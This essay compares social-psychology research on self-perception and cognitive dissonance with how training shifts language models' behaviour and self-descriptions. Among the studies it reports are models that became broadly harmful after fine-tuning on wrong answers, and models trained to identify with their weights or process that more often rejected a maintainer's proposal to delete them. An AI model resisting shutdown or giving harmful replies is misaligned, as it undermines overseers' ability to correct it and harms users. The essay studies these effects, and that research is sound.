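# Self-perception, dissonance and commitment in people, and what they explain about training language models

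## Acting, describing oneself and being trained

Since the 1950s, social psychologists have run experiments on how people's actions and their descriptions of themselves affect each other. People often describe themselves in ways that fit how they have acted, and they sometimes act to fit descriptions others have given of them. More recently, researchers have found broadly similar links in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training a model to behave differently can also change its answers to questions about itself, and training it on new statements about itself can change its behaviour. How much of the human psychology applies to models is unsettled, and the answer depends on details of both the human experiments and the training.

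A woman with no settled opinion of her own helpfulness helps a stranger carry a pram up the steps of a railway station. That evening, when someone asks what she is like, "helpful" is one of the words she uses. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, she may have reached that word as an onlooker would, by noticing what she did. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), which builds psychological theories into simulated actors, turns this idea into a procedure. Its Bem-style actor uses its own behaviour as the main data about its attitudes and works through three questions: what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what a person like that would do there. The third question leads from self-description back to action, because a woman who has concluded that she is helpful has a reason to help the next stranger.

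In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. The models then gave harmful replies to prompts unrelated to trivia, an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The researchers also asked the models to rate themselves without seeing their earlier answers. The models chose between "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. Self-rated harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62.

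When the experimenters retrained the same models on correct answers, the self-rating dropped to 0.14, while measured harmfulness dropped only to 0.43. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since the harmfulness figure counts the worst of ten replies to each prompt and the self-rating is an average. But the two smaller models still gave harmful replies after their self-ratings had largely recovered, so the models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour only loosely.

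### Two directions of coupling

A self-description is what a person or model says about its own traits, values or nature. Behaviour and self-description are coupled when training one also changes the other. The woman at the station and the trivia models are both examples of coupling from behaviour to self-description. An example of coupling from self-description to behaviour would be the woman giving more to charity after a neighbour told her that she was a helpful person.

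Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested that reverse direction. They trained five models on answers to questions about what the word "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each of five views: the model is its file of weights, its running process, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. They filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement. Then they described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these things and asked the model whether to approve. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than before this training. The rise was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to ending the other things fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training had not simply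 made the models more likely to reject any proposal.

These were choices among labelled options in a written scenario, and nothing was actually going to be deleted. For a person, carrying a pram and talking about oneself are different kinds of event. A model of this sort produces text both when it acts and when it describes itself, so the difference between the two is one of topic. Some link between them should therefore surprise us less in a model than in a person.

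Evidence that a model's behavior affects how it describes itself doesn't show that the reverse is true, and even an effect in one direction can fail to appear. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compared harmful replies with self-assessments in models fine-tuned in several ways. It distinguishes "coherent-persona" models, in which the two match, from "inverted-persona" models, in which they don't.

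### Who compares models with people

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have and explains why it mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and colleagues write that training even narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't help the user. Claude might generalise from this rule to "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person who needs help. This is very close to Bem's inference, with a model in the woman's place. Askell and colleagues present their account as their current understanding and report no experiment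 on that particular rule.

Anthropic is also betting that the effect runs in reverse, from description to behaviour, because it trains Claude on the constitution, which describes Claude at length. Anthropic found that training on documents about the constitution, or on stories of AIs that behave admirably, was surprisingly effective at changing behaviour in situations unlike the training data.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare training a model to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. They argue that training works similarly, because each example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. A writer on the forum LessWrong, in *Models differ in identity propensities*, makes a more general comparison and expects self-models to have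 the tendencies of any inference engine, whether a language model or a human brain.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) starts from psychology and runs a classic type of dissonance experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude to him then moved towards the essay's position. According to the abstract, the attitude moved much more when the model had an apparent choice of which essay to write. This closely matches the findings in people. But unlike the trivia models, GPT-4o was not trained during the experiment, and its stated attitude changed only in response to the text in its context.

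### How training changes a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. It then draws the next token according to those probabilities. The logits depend on the text so far, called the context, and on the weights, which are the billions of stored numbers the model uses to turn the context into logits.

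So we can change what a model is likely to write in two ways, by giving it different context or by training it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes models that favoured themselves in word associations and in judgements of job candidates. When the experimenters told a model that it was a different model, it favoured the assigned identity instead. That statement did not change the weights, so it has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include it. Training does change the weights, and the change is present in every later conversation. Human memory has no such clean division, because whatever the woman did at the station, or heard said about herself, leaves some trace in the same brain.

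In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example replies and adjust the weights to make those replies more likely. The quantity they reduce, called the loss, is

loss = −log p(reply | prompt)

where p(reply | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to the reply after reading the prompt. The log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so it is enough to look at a single token. Let z be the logit of the token in the example and p its probability. Then

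p = e^z / S, where S is the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

log p = z − log S

and the derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. A training step therefore pushes the target token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. It pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability.

If the model gives the example token a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If the probability is already 0.90, the push is 0.10, about a tenth as strong. A reply that the model would hardly ever have given therefore moves the logits most. This is only slightly like cognitive dissonance, in which people change a view because they acted against it. The push depends on the token's probability, not on whether the reply conflicts with the model's self-description. A cruel remark and a rare spelling get the same push at the logit if both start at 0.02.

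Why should a push on trivia answers reach the self-description at all? Because the same weights produce both. The training step carries the push on the logits back to the weights by the chain rule. Write g(A) for the gradient of the log-probability of reply A, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make A more likely fastest. After one small step of size η on A, the log-probability of some other reply B changes by about

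η × g(A) · g(B)

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, B becomes more likely, and if they are at right angles, B stays put. Let A be a wrong trivia answer and B the statement "I am harmful", and the formula gives the coupling from behaviour to self-description. Swap A and B and the product is the same. For a single small step of plain gradient descent, then, the two directions of coupling have equal strength. This need not survive thousands of steps, since the gradients change as the weights move and practical training methods rescale them. Still, it is an odd property for an analogue of human self-perception to have, and nothing in Bem's theory implies it.

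Training does not have to adjust many weights. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) studies models trained with low-rank adapters to make risky economic decisions or write insecure code. An adapter of rank r leaves a d-by-k table of weights frozen and adds to it the product of two smaller trainable tables, one d by r and the other r by k. This reduces the number of trainable values from dk to r(d + k). For a 4,000-by-4,000 table and a rank of 8, that is 64,000 values instead of 16 million.

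Reinforcement learning differs in where the replies come from. The model writes its own, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. In its basic form, the policy-gradient rule, each reply contributes

update = advantage × gradient of log p(reply | prompt)

The advantage is how much better the reply scored than a baseline, usually the average score for that prompt. For a single token, the push on the logit is the advantage times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With p = 0.02 and an advantage of 2, the push is 1.96. With an advantage of −1, it is −0.98, and the token becomes less likely. A reply that scores at the baseline changes nothing, however out of character it was. A larger advantage produces a larger change, whereas dissonance theory predicts that people paid more to argue against their own view will change it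 less.

### What an analogy has to show

Like people, a model can change how it describes itself after its behaviour changes. This is easy to show, but it leaves open whether the theory developed for people also explains the model.

For a training effect to count as dissonance, it should arise under the same conditions as dissonance in people. Dissonance experiments depend on a person who already holds a view and then acts against it. If training on any reply shifts a model's self-description, even when the reply fits the old description, then conflict is not the trigger and dissonance is the wrong name for the effect.

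It should also have the same moderators, the factors that make the effect larger or smaller. The evidence for this is mixed. Apparent choice strengthened the essay effect in GPT-4o, as it does in people. Marks and colleagues point to another promising match. A model trained on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for such code, much as acting a bully in the school play does not make someone a bully. But the size of the reward has the opposite effect to the one dissonance theory predicts.

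Comparing moderators requires a measure of effect size, and psychologists commonly use d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose people who have just helped someone rate their own helpfulness at 5.5 out of 7 on average, people who haven't helped anyone rate theirs at 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1. Then d is 0.5, and if the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the helpers rate themselves above the average of the others. The same calculation for the harmfulness scores of the trivia models gives a d of about 2.4, which would be enormous in social psychology. The two kinds of d should not be compared, however, because the standard deviation for the models measures variation among prompts put to three versions of one model, rather than variation among people.

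The human cause also needs a counterpart in the model. Festinger's dissonance is an uncomfortable state that people are motivated to reduce, and neither training rule above has a term for discomfort. Self-perception requires only an inference from conduct to character, and training could conceivably produce something that serves the same function. It looks like the better candidate of the two theories, though someone would have to find the inference inside the model or show effects that depend on it.

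The hardest requirement is that the analogy should yield a prediction that simpler accounts do not make. In human writing, many characters who do harm are also called harmful, by the narrator or by themselves. A model that has learned from such text may start both doing harm and calling itself harmful, without considering its own conduct. Vaugrante and colleagues similarly concede that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned as one more behaviour. Hao and Ho's results rule out the simplest account, that the model repeats its training statements, because those statements contained no preferences. The results do not rule out the next simplest account, that a model that has learned where its "I" ends could copy the many characters in stories who resist their own end.

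## Cognitive dissonance in people

The psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He used "cognition" to mean any opinion, belief or piece of knowledge, including what people know about themselves and their own actions. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, defines two cognitions as inconsistent when they are relevant to each other and one implies the opposite of the other. Its example is a man who cares deeply about animals and loves steak. According to Festinger's theory, holding both thoughts makes the man uncomfortable, which motivates him to do something about the inconsistency.

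He could get rid of the discomfort in several ways. He could stop eating meat, decide that animals on good farms don't suffer, or look for further reasons to eat steak, such as his health. He could also decide that the question matters little, which psychologists call trivialisation, or deny that he is responsible for what happens on farms. Most experiments measure only whether people change their attitude. If people don't, a defender of the theory can always reply that they got rid of the discomfort in a way that nobody measured. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, worry that this flexibility makes the theory impossible to refute.

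### One dollar or twenty

The best-known test concerns a person who believes one thing and has said the opposite. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, add up everything the person knows that clashes with having said it and call the sum D. They call the sum of everything that fits with having said it, such as a payment or a threat, C. The total dissonance then depends on

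D / (D + C)

Suppose a student has told a lie, and his real opinion counts for 4 against it. If his only reason for lying counts for 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If his reason counts for 12, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, so the formula can predict only the direction of an effect, not its size. Surprisingly, the smallest payment that would get him to lie leaves the most dissonance, so it should change his opinion the most.

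Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford for a study of "Measures of Performance". For half an hour, each student used one hand to fill a tray with 12 spools and empty it, over and over. For another half hour, he repeatedly turned each of 48 square pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch, taking notes, so that these tasks would look like the whole experiment.

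The experimenter then explained, falsely, that he was comparing students who knew nothing about the tasks with students who had been told beforehand that they were fun. A hired helper normally told them this. In two of the three groups, the experimenter pretended to be embarrassed and said the helper couldn't come that day. He offered the student one dollar or twenty dollars to fill in and to be on call in future. The student then told a young woman in the waiting room how enjoyable the tasks had been. The woman, who was working for the experimenters, objected that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the men assured her that it was really very interesting. The third group, the control, did the same dull tasks but did not lie about them.

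An interviewer who did not know the student's group then asked him to rate the tasks, in what looked like a separate survey by the psychology department. On a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting), the control group averaged −0.45, the men paid twenty dollars averaged −0.05, and the men paid one dollar averaged +1.35. If the amount paid made no difference, a gap this large between the paid groups would turn up about 3 times in 100. With 20 men in each group, the reported test statistic corresponds to an effect size d of about 0.70.

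The men paid one dollar changed their opinions more than the men paid twenty, but not because they had worked harder at the lie and talked themselves into it. Festinger and Carlsmith recorded the conversations with a hidden tape recorder, and two raters scored them without knowing how much each man had been paid. The twenty-dollar men scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including how convincing they sounded.

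The exclusions are a bigger worry. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 men from the analysis, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Five had become suspicious about the payment. The others had refused the job, told the woman the truth, or in one case demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. A man who won't go along with a lie is probably less likely to come to believe it, and in groups of 20, leaving out a few such men can change the average. Including two more men who rated the tasks at −4 would have lowered the one-dollar average from 1.35 to about 0.86.

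### From payment to choice

Other explanations of the payment results soon appeared, and researchers began to vary choice instead of money. In the usual induced-compliance experiment, a student writes an essay arguing against his own view. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. An instruction is a reason for writing, so it adds to C much as twenty dollars did. A student who could have refused lacks that reason and should change his attitude more.

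Many theorists came to regard choice as necessary for dissonance to change attitudes. Some added that a person who writes an essay against their own view must also expect it to do harm and feel responsible for that harm. According to Buttlar and colleagues, a 1996 experiment found that attitudes could change without these extra conditions, but choice remained central.

But free and instructed students have both contradicted themselves, so comparing them measures the effect of having an excuse, not the effect of the inconsistency. To measure the effect of inconsistency, an experiment also needs people who have not contradicted themselves. Critics were asking for better control groups by 1964, but most researchers kept comparing high choice with low choice.

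### Evidence for the discomfort

Festinger's theory requires a feeling of discomfort, but for years experimenters mostly inferred that feeling from the attitude change it was supposed to cause. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tried to test for it by giving participants a dummy pill that they believed would put them in a bad mood. *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* (Bran and Vaidis, 2020) reports that those in a position to feel dissonance blamed the pill for their discomfort and did not go on to reduce the inconsistency. This is good evidence that discomfort helps cause the attitude change, because a person who calmly infers his attitude from his conduct has no discomfort to blame on a pill. But the study had only 70 participants spread over seven conditions.

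Other researchers measured the body directly. People sweat more, as measured by the skin's electrical conductance, during and after writing such essays, and a muscle used in frowning becomes more active. Their heart rate doesn't rise. People will also attribute their arousal to cartoons or a comedy routine, which is odd if the arousal is unpleasant. This led some psychologists to propose that the arousal is neutral until the person decides what caused it.

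In an experiment with 130 people, Bran and Vaidis found that participants in the dissonance condition of an essay task felt less pleasure than a control group, but their arousal did not differ significantly. Arguing against one's own view is probably somewhat unpleasant. It is much less clear whether people then feel one specific state, distinct from guilt or shame, and Bran and Vaidis doubt that researchers can find out with the standard questionnaire.

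### Dissonance and the self

Elliot Aronson, a student of Festinger's, argued that dissonance depends on inconsistency with a person's idea of himself. The Stanford men could live with having said that dull tasks were fun, but it was harder to reconcile "I am an honest man" with "I deceived a stranger for a dollar". Another textbook chapter, also called *Cognitive Dissonance*, adds that accepting a dollar as a good reason to lie would make the student a cheap liar. He can avoid this by deciding that what he said was true. On Aronson's view, a man who already thinks of himself as a liar should feel little dissonance and change his opinion very little.

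Claude Steele thought the threat was more general. In his account, people protect their sense of being worthy and capable, and they can restore it without dealing with the lie. He and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that people changed their attitudes less after writing an essay if they could affirm something else they valued. The groups were tiny, with only six people per condition in one of the experiments. Aronson would expect people who think highly of themselves to change more, because the lie clashes more with their self-image, while Steele would expect them to change less, because they have more sources of self-worth to draw on.

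If Aronson's version of dissonance theory applied to language models, training on lies should shift a model's self-description more if the model initially called itself honest. But such a model probably also assigns lies a low probability, and improbable replies produce the largest training updates, so a larger shift would not be evidence of a threatened self-image.

### The 2024 replication

Most of these findings come from small experiments, and until recently nobody had repeated the standard one on a large scale. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test based on an experiment that Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published in 1983. Croyle and Cooper divided 30 students who opposed a campus alcohol ban into three groups of ten and asked them to write essays. The effect was very large, with a d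 of 2.40, compared with about 0.43 for a typical effect in social psychology.

Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students for the replication. Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed its purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the following year. They also excluded one laboratory where more than half the students had dropped out, leaving 3,822 students. In nearly every laboratory, the students read that a university committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees and would see their arguments.

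Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the rise. The experimenter told one group to go ahead. The experimenter told students in the other group that taking part was "completely up to you", waited for them to agree, and gave them a consent form to sign. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to consider. Vaidis and colleagues included this neutral essay to measure the effect of the inconsistency separately from the effect of choice.

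| Average rating | Argued for the rise, free to refuse | Argued for the rise, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Favoured the rise, weeks before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Favoured the rise, after writing (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

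The choice manipulation worked, in that students who could refuse felt freer than those who had to write (d = 0.77). But high choice, compared with low choice, had no significant effect on their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier reviews had put the average effect in such experiments at 0.51 or 0.81. Removing the students who had refused or had written the wrong kind of argument barely changed the result, and the effects did not differ significantly between laboratories.

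Students who freely argued for the rise did end up more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, by about half a point on a nine-point scale (d = 0.26), though most still strongly opposed it. The neutral group had also become about half a point more favourable since the first survey, so the essay accounted for only about half of the one-point shift among students who argued for the rise. The rest may have come from hearing that a committee was taking the idea seriously.

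GPT-4o's attitude to Putin shifted more when it seemed to have a choice of essay. This matches the results of the older, smaller experiments on people, but not those of the largest, in which choice had no effect on attitude change.

### What moved the students

Vaidis and colleagues discuss three explanations for the effect of the essay. One is that the inconsistency itself was enough to produce it, as Festinger originally proposed and some recent versions of the theory hold. In support of this, students who argued for the rise felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote the neutral essay. But the results also count against the original theory. Festinger and Carlsmith held that any pressure to speak reduces dissonance, so students who had to write should have changed less than students who could refuse.

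Discomfort was also related to attitudes in the opposite direction from what dissonance theory predicts. Among students who had freely argued for the rise, each extra point of discomfort went with an attitude 0.28 points less favourable to it. If discomfort had produced the gap in attitudes between these students and the neutral group, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap. When Vaidis and colleagues made that adjustment, the gap grew from 0.46 to 0.51. The students most opposed to the rise may have felt the most discomfort while writing and also been the hardest to persuade. Or those who changed their attitude may have relieved their discomfort before they were asked about it. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to settle this.

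Bem proposed another explanation, that the students inferred their attitude from the essay they had just written. Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort counts against this, since Bem's theory involves no unpleasant feeling. But the discomfort may not have caused the change of attitude, since a student might dislike writing the essay and still infer her attitude from it afterwards.

The remaining explanation is self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees will probably find some, and may find them slightly convincing. This requires no inner conflict, and there is no obvious reason it should depend on choice. Festinger and Carlsmith had to deal with an older result of this kind. In the 1950s, Irving Janis and Bert King had found that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinion more than people who read out a prepared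 one. Both groups said something they didn't believe, but the improvisers had to think of the arguments themselves.

The 1959 tape recordings ruled out self-persuasion as an explanation only for the difference between the one-dollar and twenty-dollar groups, not for the difference between arguing for a fee rise and writing about something else. In the replication, everyone who argued against their own view also had to come up with arguments for the other side, and the neutral group did neither, so the design can't separate the effects of inconsistency and self-persuasion. Still, self-persuasion fits the results most easily, because it explains both why the essay had a small effect and why choice had none.

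### The argument over the result

Several psychologists replied that the replication had not fairly tested the effect of choice. The dissonance researchers Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they should have experienced dissonance too, and the two groups would have similar results. Sleegers and colleagues, replying for the replication team, agreed that the rating was high by past standards. But they found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer and the researchers had interpreted the results as support for the theory.

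Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data using how free the students said they felt, regardless of their group. Students who argued for the rise moved towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice. This is the best evidence in the data for the traditional view, but it is a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong views may feel less free when writing against those views and also be less willing to give them up. They add that in the neutral group, students who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

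The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, or that an unrelated task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that both should have weakened the effect of the essay as well. They added that dissonance would hardly ever occur in ordinary life if a short task beforehand were enough to abolish it, because people are almost always in the middle of something.

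In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), an article for *Psychology Today*, the Harmon-Joneses ask why anyone would choose to replicate Croyle and Cooper, who got the predicted attitude change in only one of their two experiments. Vaidis and colleagues had already explained that they chose the study because it measured attitudes before and after the essay and used two control groups. The objection also weakens the original finding, since an effect that appears in one of two experiments with ten people per group was never well established.

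Sleegers and colleagues then collected 104 studies that had manipulated choice and used an essay of this kind. The studies averaged about 17 people per condition, and none had registered its analysis in advance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, a researcher needs 86 people in each of two groups, and the largest earlier study had 70. With 17 per group, the chance is about 23 per cent. At those odds, journals would be unlikely to have filled with positive results unless the true effect was much larger or many failed experiments went unpublished. The replication makes a much larger effect hard to believe.

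The Harmon-Joneses remain confident that the effect of choice is real, and they cite the GPT-4o experiment, which Eddie Harmon-Jones co-wrote, as possibly the best proof that people show it. They reason that the model must have picked up the tendency from humans. But the model could have picked it up from psychology textbooks, which have described the effect for decades.

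## Consistency effects within a model's conversation

The experiment that the Harmon-Joneses cite applied the induced-compliance procedure to GPT-4o, using conversations instead of student participants. For the first of the two studies in *Kernels of Selfhood*, the psychologists Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and three co-authors opened 150 separate ChatGPT conversations in October 2024. They asked for a 600-word essay in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 conversations, an essay against him in another 50, and an essay about the normal distribution (the bell curve) in the rest. As in many experiments on people, they made the side appear to be a choice. They told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" its side, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other.

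They then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to give its "true perceptions" of Putin without relying on the essay. Without these instructions, the request for an essay praising Putin might have led the model to give the high ratings the user seemed to want. GPT-4o rated his leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, which included the essay but not the other ratings. Ratings varied by day and by ChatGPT account, so the researchers always ran one conversation of each kind on the same account and the same day.

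They combined the ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations from the overall average. The score was 1.04 after favourable essays, 0.00 after essays on statistics and −1.03 after hostile ones. The difference between favourable and hostile essays gives a d of 3.8. Like the d for the trivia models, it can't be compared with those from experiments on people. The difference is less startling in raw points. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, an article based on interviews with the researchers, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one, and his effect on Russia two points higher. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

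The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the prompts offered GPT-4o a choice, as in the first study, and the other half told it that it "must" write a particular essay.

| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations | Free to choose | Told to write |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| After an essay on the normal distribution | 0.01 | −0.10 |
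| After an essay against Putin | −1.08 | −0.91 |
| d, for against against | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Choice widened the gap between favourable and hostile essays by about a third, from 1.76 to 2.32, so roughly three-quarters of the effect appeared without any choice. That part best matches the 39-laboratory replication, in which students changed as much without a choice as with one, although Lehr and his co-authors call it atypical of people.

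### The objection from context

A conversation full of praise for Putin is likely to continue with more praise. This would be a context effect, in which the text the model is currently reading causes the change and its weights stay the same. *Kernels of Selfhood* accepts that such an effect may explain the first study and the shift that occurred when the model had no choice. Its argument relies on the extra shift that occurred when the model had a choice, because carry-over from the essay shouldn't depend on who decided the model would write it.

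Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that everything GPT-4o writes depends on its context, and the words that offer or withhold a choice are part of that context, so one cannot rule context out as a rival explanation. Small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's answers dramatically, and nobody takes those changes as evidence of a self.

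They also reran the first Putin study three times. In some runs GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the experimenters put a ready-made essay into the user's message. The first rerun used the chat interface, the second used OpenAI's programming interface, and the third put the whole exchange in a single block of text that labelled each part as the model's or the user's. The ratings moved towards the essay every time, whoever had written it. Dissonance is a poor name for a shift that occurs even when the model didn't write the essay, because a student who reads someone else's essay has not contradicted himself.

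This addresses the first study better than the second. Cummins and colleagues did not rerun the choice manipulation, which their opponents had said context could not explain. A shift in both conditions also does not prove that both shifts had the same cause. A model that reads a user's essay praising Putin may be deferring to the user's apparent opinion, but deference is a less likely explanation when the model wrote the essay on request.

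Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject the charge that they treated the model as human. They point out that they described the effect as mimicry and denied that it indicates sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. So both sides agree that GPT-4o can produce the pattern without feeling any discomfort, but they disagree about whether its sensitivity to choice is a reason to credit it with something like a self.

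### From choice to a self

*Kernels of Selfhood* concludes that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". The argument is roughly this:

1. GPT-4o's ratings shift more when the prompt offers a choice of essay.
2. The offer of choice causes the larger shift, rather than some other difference between the prompts or the essays.
3. In people, choice has this effect because they relate the act to a self.
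4. Whatever produces the same pattern in a model does the same job as that self.

The ratings did shift more with choice in the main study, although the researchers had originally expected choice to make no difference. But the effect looks sensitive to details, and a few of the 12 pilot studies gave weaker support. In the first pilot, choice lowered the leadership rating from 2.88 to 2.10 after a hostile essay but did not raise it after a favourable one (5.24 without choice, 5.14 with it). In the main study, choice made a larger difference after favourable essays, which the researchers attribute to a slight general rise in ratings under choice. They had also changed the prompts between the two studies to match the two versions more closely.

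Even the final prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The no-choice version ends "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin". The choice version is polite, mentions both sides of the question twice and explains which essays the researchers lack. Any of these differences could affect the later ratings. For instance, an insistent user may make the essay look more like an assignment with no bearing on what follows. A fairer test would include an insistent prompt that leaves the side open and a polite prompt that assigns it.

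The researchers checked whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice, and so been persuaded more by them. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for clarity, for how favourable they were to Putin, for how highly their author seemed to think of him, and for how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them. They didn't ask about persuasiveness directly because Claude had refused in a pilot to call pro-Putin essays persuasive. The essays differed slightly between conditions, but adjusting for these differences reduced the estimated choice effect only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations. Essay quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity, which left little variation in clarity to adjust for.

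The 39-laboratory replication weakened the claim about people, and even where choice does matter, the explanation need not involve a self. If you read that a columnist volunteered to write in praise of Putin, you would probably guess that he admires Putin. You would be less sure if his editor had ordered the piece. You can make this inference about a stranger or a character in a novel. A model that predicts what the writer of an essay will say next could use the same clue without treating that writer as itself.

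The remaining question is whether a similar pattern reflects a similar function. On a modest reading, saying that a model has a "functional analog" of a self means only that it responds differently to text presented as its own than to the same text presented as someone else's, and experimenters can test this.

### The model's own answer and another's

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports such a test. A model answered a question and later had a chance to change its answer. In some runs it could see its first answer, and in others the experimenters hid it. The model kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible, a tendency known as choice-supportive bias.

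The experimenters then told the model that the original answer had come from a different model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model switched in 33.2 per cent of runs with the answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. Mentioning the similar size removed one sensible reason to trust the other model less.

Cummins and colleagues argue that a model does not meaningfully distinguish text it generated from text the user supplied, since both end up in the same context. The switching results suggest this claim is too strong. The context also includes labels marking who wrote what, and a model can respond to them. In the Putin reruns, the ratings changed regardless of who had written the essay, but authorship might still have affected how much they changed.

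The modest claim has some support, at least for factual answers. But this evidence falls well short of showing a drive for consistency, because human writing is full of speakers who stand by what they said, and a model could learn to continue a speaker's part in the same way. For the Putin ratings, a more informative experiment would vary both choice and authorship. If the ratings moved just as much after GPT-4o read that another writer had freely chosen which essay to write, GPT-4o would be treating choice as a clue about writers in general.

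### People, or the published account of people

If GPT-4o learned the choice effect from psychology textbooks, it reproduced what psychologists wrote about people rather than how people behave. Researchers need experiments whose published results turned out to be wrong, or at least failed to replicate, to tell the two apart.

*Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, provides human results to compare with a model's. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* ran GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through experiments from that project and compared its effects with both the original findings and the replications. In one experiment, people read a passage that described a natural event as either structured or random, and then reported how willing they were to pursue a goal. The original effect had a d of 0.49, while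 the replication found −0.02 and GPT-3.5 produced 0.06, so the model's result was close to the replication's. In another experiment, the model's answers to two questions were negatively correlated, although both human samples had shown a positive correlation. Six experiments could not be analysed because of what the study calls a "correct answer" effect.

One match with a failed replication doesn't rule out that GPT-4o is copying the textbooks. Textbooks describe dissonance constantly, but a less famous finding may appear too rarely in the training text for a model to reproduce it.

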